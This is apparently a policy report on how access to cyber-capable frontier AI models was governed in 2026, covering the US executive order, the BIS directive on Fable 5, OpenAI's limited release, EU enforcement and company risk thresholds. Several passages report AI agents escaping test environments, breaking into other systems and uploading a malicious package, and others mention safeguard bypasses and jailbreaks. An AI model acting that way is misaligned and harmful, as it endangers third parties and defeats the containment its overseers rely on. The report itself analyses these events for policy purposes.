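| Train a model that matches the leaders | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027; a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3–5 billion to build | A leading model under its own control, for as long as it can keep up |
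| Host open-weight or licensed models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A fallback for government and critical infrastructure |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Less than $10 million per model | Better results in a national language or specialist field |
| Test models and train staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | People who can judge and run the models it obtains |

The first option is out of reach for nearly every country, as the paper concludes. The cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. At those rates, a country that matched the leaders once would have to spend 6 to 12 times as much to match them again two years later.

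A country could spend less by training a model slightly behind the best ones, but it would probably still spend a lot of money on something worse than it could download for free. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a determined country could always build last year's model. But in July, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

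Training a national model therefore makes sense mainly as insurance in case open releases stop. In July, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could also hold back future ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store copies of the weights and own enough hardware to run them. Nobody can easily withdraw a stored copy, but it will fall further behind newer models.

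The paper compares AI with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis. The comparison explains why allies don't fully trust assurances, but it overstates the value of investing in national AI, because a cyber-capable model can fall behind in a few months while a navigation satellite stays useful for many years.

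Britain's experience suggests that even a well-prepared country remains dependent. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and AISI is one of the world's leading testers of AI models. But the supercomputer Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts. British users, like everyone else, lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June.

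Hosting a fallback model at home is much easier to justify than training one. It costs a small fraction as much and would cover routine work such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. Hugging Face showed in July that hosting a fallback can also work in an emergency.

Even so, better models may not be what most organisations lack. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). A national model won't help much if the delay comes from slow approvals and fear of breaking things. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this point and argue that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more protection today by improving basic security than by training models.

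### Vendors, small firms and volunteers

Anthropic's launch partners included three companies that sell security products: Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Their competitors had to sell against companies that were already learning what Mythos Preview could do. Some could turn to OpenAI instead, and Raconteur lists the British security vendor Sophos among the companies with access to GPT-5.5 in May. In June the vendors with access had trouble too, and Ferren describes widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market after the US order. The evidence of harm to excluded vendors is mostly statements, not sales figures, so we can't tell how many customers they lost, if any.

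Some organisations with early access also disliked relying on a few closed models. On 24 July, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, all Glasswing launch partners, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and others in signing a public statement supporting open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that concentrating capability in a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Several signatories also had a commercial interest, because they sell chips or cloud services for running open models.

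Many start-ups already use open models. Two days before that statement, the Little Tech Association wrote to the US government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. The letter cited a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. The survey covered all kinds of work, and low prices may explain the choice better than fear of losing access.

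A small firm that uses open-weight models still depends on suppliers. The largest models need dozens of specialised processors, so most firms would rent them from a hosting company, which can impose its own checks and limits. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough to analyse such an attack. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four "sparks", apparently NVIDIA's desktop AI computers. If that is right, a medium-sized company could afford a fallback, but would need to set it up before an attack.

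The loss to a small organisation without access is hard to estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved over $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations probably had better security in other ways too, and the study came out long before Mythos.

Many volunteers who maintain open-source software already receive more reports of flaws than they can handle, so another model that finds more may help them less than someone who can write and check the fixes. The Commission planned to start a pilot campaign in the last quarter of 2026 to speed up patching of the most critical open-source software, according to the *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (2026).

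The Commission's planned guidance on access may do less for volunteer maintainers. They are not among its examples of eligible groups, which include public authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers. The list is not final, and some maintainers might qualify as researchers.

Free access could also end for financial reasons. Anthropic has paid for much of the open-source work through credits and donations. Ferren warns that AI companies preparing to go public may find such spending harder to justify, and suggests that the US government should help fund it.

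### The case for changing the rules quickly

Developers can reply that stable rules would soon have been out of date. In April, Anthropic had good reason to keep Mythos-level models away from the public. Two months later, it had safeguards that it considered strong enough for a general release. If it had promised to keep the April terms for a year, many defenders would have waited needlessly.

New dangers can also appear suddenly. The Next Web reported that on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. A developer that learns something like this can't wait out a three-month notice period before restricting a model.

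OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It delayed the release by some weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Forlini reports, and then gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a few testers at first. Starting with tight limits blocks some legitimate requests. It is still sensible when the harm is uncertain, because a developer can quickly correct a refusal but can't undo a successful attack.

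This is a strong argument for letting developers tighten access quickly, but it justifies few of the problems described here. Opus and Fable refused Hugging Face's requests because of their ordinary safeguards, not because Anthropic had just discovered a new threat. The criteria for joining Glasswing were unclear from the start. ENISA waited more than three months for a model that Anthropic had already agreed in principle to provide. Caution about a new model might explain why ENISA and AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic declined to comment on ENISA's access.

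A developer that tightens its rules could give users a reason, tell them which work may continue, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that incident responders, infrastructure operators and national cybersecurity agencies in allied countries should keep priority access even when a developer or government restricts everyone else. For this to work, developers would have to vet those teams and test their access before an emergency.

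The Commission wants its guidance to include a plan for what the EU should do when a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. But the guidance will create no new obligations for developers, and The Record notes that the action plan behind it has no legal force. European security teams will therefore still need their own fallback.

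## What changed when governments intervened?

Within two weeks in June 2026, the US government overrode release decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI, though Congress had passed no law on when or how the government should do so. By autumn, the White House had a say in when the leading closed American models came out and who got them first. The companies still made most of the other choices.

### What the law required in April

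Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations and OpenAI picked the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber without needing permission. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thezvi quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful models, and that no agency had clear authority to step in.

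The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, was the closest thing to a federal reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for publishing the test results and left out some leading developers.

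CAISI's own position was also insecure. In April the White House abruptly asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after days in the job, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing too. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

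The export-control agency BIS had a power it could use to control access to an AI model but had never used it for that purpose, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit for government records.

Some state and European laws already applied. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek fines for violations. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but does not take effect until January 2027. Under the EU AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models already had to assess and reduce serious risks, but the European Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so.

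All three laws deal with how a company manages risk, and none specified which defenders Anthropic or OpenAI should serve. Meanwhile, the White House was trying to discourage state rules. A December 2025 order directed advisers to seek a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

### The order of 2 June

President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order because he thought it would be too burdensome, then signed it after one change, which cut the government's time to review new models from 90 days to 30.

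The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process in three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
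3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will have early access.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many news reports described a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last, so a model could in principle stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes.

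The order gave the government a role in deciding who would get a head start, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided on their own. This was a larger change than the 30 days. Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing to about 200 organisations on the same day as the order, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

Participation is voluntary, and section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including BIS's power over exports.

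### Nineteen days without Fable

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a BIS directive. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive could apply within the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

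The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept its restrictions on Fable (Fortune, 2026). The government chose the group, and Protect Democracy says neither the members' names nor the selection criteria have become public. On 30 June BIS lifted all the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic restored global access to Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

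For part of June, Mythos, the more dangerous model, was back in use while Fable, the public model, was not. That order makes sense if the concern was that unknown users might bypass Fable's safeguards, because the government knew who was using Mythos.

### Was there a good reason to withdraw the models?

The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have to infer its case. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so anyone who could reliably bypass them would have something close to Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a way. A government that hears of a working bypass can't publish the details without spreading it, and can't wait months for a hearing. These are reasonable grounds for acting fast and keeping the technique secret.

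They fit the directive less well. The directive applied only to foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the same bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations had, including foreign companies that were using it to repair widely used software. Export control was the tool available to the government, but it restricts access by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is an attacker.

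The evidence Anthropic describes was thin. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described only one narrow technique, in conversation. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, it turned up a few known, minor vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

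Anthropic wanted its product back, but an outside expert reached a similar view. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the AI security company Corridor, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He found that Fable posed no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He added that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

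Stamos based that last remark on an impression rather than a survey, and he may not have seen everything the government had. His main point is harder to dismiss. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the directive took from them.

Still, a technique that unlocks help with easy flaws might also unlock help with hard ones. Testing it on difficult targets and comparing the results with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 would have settled this. Anthropic said the bypasses it had seen gave no help specific to a Mythos-class model, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. On the public evidence, the directive looks like an overreaction, though it may have been made in good faith.

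Some critics suspect that the government's stated reason for its order to Anthropic was not honest. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were using the law to hurt the company, with which they had been feuding over military uses of Claude. Allies of the administration deny this, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from a US law and policy institute. Two weeks later, the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, and this makes pure retaliation less likely. However, it made a request of OpenAI where it had given Anthropic an order, which gives the critics some support.

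### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. Before the launch, it showed the government its plans and what the models could do, and the government asked the company to start with a smaller release. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. About 20 customers had approval to use Sol, the strongest model in the series. Officials approved them one at a time, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

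OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. Without government intervention, OpenAI would therefore have sold Sol to the public that day. This makes GPT-5.6 a clearer test of government influence than Fable, because no law prevented the launch and a request was enough to change OpenAI's plans.

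OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview bad news. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, so the request delayed the launch by about two weeks. The delay was modest by most standards, but it was nearly as long as OpenAI had taken in February to bring GPT-5.3-Codex to its API.

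### Is this licensing?

A licence is permission that someone must get before acting, with a penalty for acting without it. The order says it creates no such requirement, and the Congressional Research Service reads it as stopping short of formal licensing. Critics with quite different politics say the government created a licensing requirement anyway.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was among the first to make this argument. Its author had called the "voluntary" programme an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed the order, and by 26 June thought the month's events had proved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, gives the fullest version. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government had shown with Fable that it could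 take a model away from everyone in an evening. Every later request therefore carried a threat, which OpenAI presumably noticed. Mondaq's *License To Model*, written for business clients, likewise describes a voluntary framework backed by export controls.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, repeated the label in October. By then the framework was complete but secret, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the earlier piece, so the two count as one opinion.

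Just Security's analysis, which predates the directive, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing through an order that invokes no statute, and that courts would have blocked any attempt. It argues that a voluntary scheme works because the White House gains control over an important technology, while the leading companies gain official approval and a barrier against smaller rivals.

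The prediction about the courts was not tested, because the government used export law, which does rest on a statute and which Congress has largely shielded from ordinary court review. The point about shared interests has some support. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no laboratory should decide on releases unilaterally, and Anthropic says that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. But Altman did not sound in June as if he had got what he wanted.

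The label fits some cases better than others. It is almost literally accurate for Fable and Mythos, because The Next Web describes the measure that BIS dropped on 30 June as a licence requirement. OpenAI could lawfully have refused in the case of GPT-5.6, though nobody knows what would have happened if it had. The Brennan Center raised the same question about the 30-day review, noting that a developer can apparently release a model over the government's objections but would risk legal and financial retaliation. Until a company does so, the difference between a request and a requirement remains untested.

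"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes how the government treated the two leading developers in the summer of 2026. The term may even be too generous, because an ordinary licensing system would have published criteria and given refused applicants a reason and an appeal. Anthropic received a letter without specifics, and the companies that hoped to use Sol were given no reason or appeal.

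### The secret framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed that the government had finished its framework on time. The official would not describe the contents, telling reporters that even unclassified documents need not go to everyone. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

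Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued. It also wanted to know the terms on which companies take part, who the partners are, and the legal basis. It did not ask for the classified tests. The government has good reason to keep those secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, and an attacker could learn what officials fear most.

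The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any information on its AI testing framework, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September. The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list.

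| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The 28 messages began the day before OpenAI's limited preview, more than a month before the framework was finished, and continued for at least six weeks after it was finished. So the government was clearing early users regularly, not only in the June emergency. The government says it is withholding the messages because the partner names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House cyber office. The companies apparently proposed the partners, and officials decided which ones to clear.

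The stated legal authority is weaker than one would expect. A draft executive order can show what lawyers discussed, but it can't give the government a power that Congress hasn't granted. Three months after one of its officials implied that the framework was unclassified, the government withheld it, partly under a national security exemption meant for classified material. It may have classified the text after the official's statement. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

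A few details of the framework have leaked. It covers closed models and exempts open-source ones, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. It also limits how a developer's own employees can use a new model during the 30 days. If that is right, the review also covers internal deployment, which companies had previously controlled completely.

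It is hard to judge whether the reviewers can do the job. The order gives the main testing role to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. CAISI, which already had the experience and the relationships with developers, got orders in June to stop publishing its assessments. It did publish one in August with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), on the Chinese model Kimi K3, but nobody outside government can check its recent findings on American models.

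The White House also tried to control which foreign governments could test new models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from AISI until US agencies had finished their own tests, according to a Politico report relayed by Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, because the companies are American and the United States wants to secure its own systems first. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations, which would explain why AISI and the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have it. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

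The reasoning is the same as Anthropic's for Project Glasswing in April, but applied to American systems instead of the most widely used software. It has a drawback that Glasswing did not. AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable in a brief first test, and excluding such a tester, even for a few weeks, removes a check when it is most useful.

### Europe and the courts

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

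The European Commission's first big cases under the AI Act look likely to be about containment. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can punish a company for a risky product but not for an accident like the one that hit Hugging Face in July, which involved models no customer was using.

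Even a successful investigation would not let the Commission choose who gets a restricted model. The Commission can examine a model for compliance with the Act and can take one off the European market. Neither power lets it order Anthropic to supply a bank in Frankfurt, and a ban would leave European defenders with less access than before.

Two American lawsuits also concern safety. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They base their case on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings about the technology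 from the companies' own leaders.

California's claim is more conventional than the nonprofits' because it concerns a specific event with an identifiable victim. If it succeeds, developers will have a strong financial reason to test models more carefully, though only after harm has occurred. The nonprofits are asking for much more. If a court agreed with them, developers would never face release decisions about the next generation of models, and judges may well think a legislature should make such a large choice.

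The government actions of 2026 fall into two kinds, and only the American executive did much about access.

| Measure | Testing and safety | Who gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents | No rule |
| EU AI Act | Developers assess and reduce serious risks; the Commission can evaluate models and impose fines | The Commission can restrict sales but can't require them |
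| Executive order of 2 June | Classified tests of cyber ability, if the developer agrees | The government goes first and helps choose the partners |
| Directive of 12 June | No published standard for Fable to meet | No foreign nationals |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | No published standard | About 20 approved customers for Sol |
| California's lawsuit | Alleges inadequate safeguards | No claim |

Rules on safety and rules on access need different justifications. A safety rule depends on whether a model is too dangerous to release in a given form, which a public test with a published standard could determine. A rule on access favors some people over others when all of them may be honest, so the public needs to know the criteria and the reasons. In 2026 governments did roughly the reverse of what each kind of rule needs. The safety rules were mostly public and fairly general, while the US government's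 decisions on access were specific and secret.

### What companies still decide alone

Governments added their own discretion to that of the companies. A security firm that wanted access to Sol in late June had to be chosen by OpenAI and approved by the White House, and a firm that was turned down could not tell which of the two had refused it. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, which was already the main weakness of the companies' own programmes.

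Requiring a second approval blocks more harmful releases, but it also blocks more beneficial ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the developer and the government each misjudge a release 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a harmful release goes ahead 4% of the time instead of 20%, and a beneficial one goes ahead 64% of the time instead of 80%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because officials rely on developers for much of their information. Developers outside the arrangement can also release what the others hold back.

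The government's influence was strongest over the timing of a launch and the first group of users. It also helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest tier. The companies kept the following choices, as far as the public record shows:

- **How strict the safeguards are.** Anthropic loosened Fable's cybersecurity filters in November, and users have learned of no outside standard that it had to meet.
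- **Who qualifies for the lower tiers.** Anthropic wrote the rules for Defense Access and Red Team Access, and OpenAI those for Daybreak. Each hears its own appeals.
- **Channels, prices and records.** No government decided that GPT-5.3-Codex should reach the API late or that Fable customers should accept 30 days of data retention.
- **Whether to hold a model back.** OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short of its own standards.
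- **What to build and use internally.** The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, calls undisclosed models a loophole, because the most capable ones exist inside companies before anyone else knows about them. California requires large developers to send it summaries of the risks from internal use, but it does not approve that use.

Companies also still decide alone whether to publish a model's weights. The framework reportedly exempts open-source models, and the US government has no control over a Chinese company's decision to release one. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July, about three weeks after GPT-5.6 got clearance. The exemption may be practical, since a 30-day review would do little to stop a foreign company from posting weights online. But it means the review covers only models that a developer can still withdraw after release, as Anthropic did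 on 12 June within 90 minutes.

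## Why are there no common rules, and what has been proposed?

By December 2026 the leading developers were warning each other about attacks on their models, describing cyber risks in similar terms and signing joint statements. They still had no common rule about who should get a cyber-capable model.

### What the developers share

Much of the cooperation goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists these as weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that discovers a new jailbreak can warn the others before attackers try it on their models.

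None of the three categories covers who should have access to a model, or through which channel. The agreement might help members block the same attackers, but it doesn't help them give the same defenders access.

The Frontier Model Forum's report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) describes how the Forum's members identify cyber threats, test models and choose safeguards. The members broadly agree on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help. They also agree that no single test can show whether a model poses either danger.

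The report lists staged releases and trusted-access programmes among the safeguards a developer might use. It notes that applicants can fake credentials, trusted organisations can employ dishonest people, and small organisations may not have the staff to meet strict vetting requirements. But it does not prescribe any combination of safeguards, set out who should qualify, or compare one channel with another. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber eight days before the report, and Anthropic launched Project Glasswing less than two months after it, so each company wrote its access rules without a common standard.

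The developers also sign public statements together. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others called on governments and technology companies to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. On 4 December, executives from several developers attended a Buckingham Palace reception to launch the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles had sponsored. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026). Under one of them, developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This principle could have supported both Anthropic's short list of partners in April and OpenAI's long one.

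### Different thresholds for similar dangers

Company safety frameworks come closest to a common set of rules, because each ties safeguards to what a model can do. The Forum's report sets out its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Whether the bottleneck was real and the model removes it |
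| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from a broad goal | Whether the targets were well defended and the model worked alone |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | What counts as significant |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | How much harm real attackers would do with the model |

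Developers revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed, though OpenAI rated Astra in September against almost the same Critical definition.

Suppose a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary business software but fails against well-defended systems. OpenAI would probably rate it High. Anthropic would have to decide whether the model gave attackers significant help, which might depend on how skilled they already were. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. The three companies could reach different conclusions from the same test results, even if each was careful.

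Amazon's threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond what people can already get from public research and tools. If a rival publishes a strong open-weight model, Amazon's own model adds less and could fall below the threshold without having changed. This is reasonable as a measure of the extra harm Amazon would cause. But if every developer used the same rule, the least cautious one would loosen the limits for all of them, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

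California's SB 53 makes each large developer follow its own published framework, so two companies can comply and still use different thresholds. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. If the state pressed developers to define words like "significant", their definitions might converge.

Even identical thresholds would not determine who gets access to a model, since OpenAI sold one model rated Critical to the public and limited another to a few vetted customers.

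### Why the companies have not agreed

Developers disagree about whether wide or narrow access is safer. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite positions in April but had moved much closer together by October. They still disagree more with companies that publish weights. Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Yet about a month after Tang made that case, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first. In practice, developers in the US and China seem to accept giving defenders early access, and differ mainly on what should happen when that period ends.

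Better evidence might narrow the disagreement, but nobody has measured how much damage opportunistic attackers would do with such a model.

Commercial competition makes agreement harder. A developer can win customers by offering access that a rival has not granted, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the EU while Anthropic's talks dragged on. A company that tightens its rules alone may lose business to a less strict competitor. If all companies tightened their rules together, none would lose out to the others, but competition authorities are suspicious of such agreements because they reduce competition between companies.

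Secrecy also hinders a common way of measuring models, which companies need before they can apply a common rule. The Forum's report gives an incomplete list of nine cyber benchmarks that its members have cited. The only one that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used was SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary programming. The Forum says that even results on the same kind of test are hard to compare, because each company gives its models different tools and instructions. Outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoid this problem by running several companies' models through the same simulated attack.

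Some of the secrecy is justified. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that publications about AI and cyber threats can create security risks, so experts review everything before publication. But a rule about who may apply for access to a model reveals much less to an attacker than a list of attacks the model can carry out.

Surprise is a weaker excuse for the lack of rules. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that Mythos Preview's abilities should not have shocked anyone. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) cites an early 2025 forecast that the best models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

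A programming test is only indirect evidence of hacking ability, though, and Meserole's other figures suggest a much steeper rise. Google's vulnerability-finding agent had reported about 20 unknown flaws by August 2025, while Mythos Preview found thousands in a few weeks. Developers could reasonably have been surprised by the size of the increase, but they had nearly two years of warning that one was coming. They could have agreed in 2025 on how people should apply for access, then decided which groups were eligible once they had a model to test.

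### What competition law allows

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals that limit what they sell or to whom. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* separates fairly safe subjects from risky ones. Companies can usually exchange technical information about threats and vulnerabilities, and a 2014 statement from the US competition agencies supports this for cybersecurity. Agreements about release dates, deployment conditions or the pace of development are riskier, because companies normally compete on these things.

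A joint rule on access would fall somewhere in between. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a list of security firms that neither would supply, a firm on the list would lose both leading US suppliers at once and could accuse them of a boycott. The risk would be lower if an independent body published a vetting standard and each company decided for itself whether to use it.

The companies have reason to worry about private lawsuits. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported the idea the same day. Nine days later, the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming their paying subscribers. That suit concerns the pace of development, but a firm that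 two developers turned away under a joint rule might bring a similar one.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Former chair Lina Khan also saw no need for special treatment. The Justice Department's competition chief, Stanley Woodward, was more encouraging and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

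The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a panel of competition experts in November. Most rejected an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doesn't name the experts or count their votes, so it is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many experts held each view. One expert warned that judges may have no power to weigh safety against lost competition. The expert cited a case in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding partly as a way to protect public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

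Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that the US law on joint research ventures gives developers partial antitrust protection at best. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan, but the letter doesn't stop a private company from suing.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to joint decisions by AI developers about customers and release dates. But it is a poor explanation for the lack of published criteria, because a developer can publish its own without a rival's agreement, as Anthropic did with its entry requirements in October.

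### The planned Standards Authority

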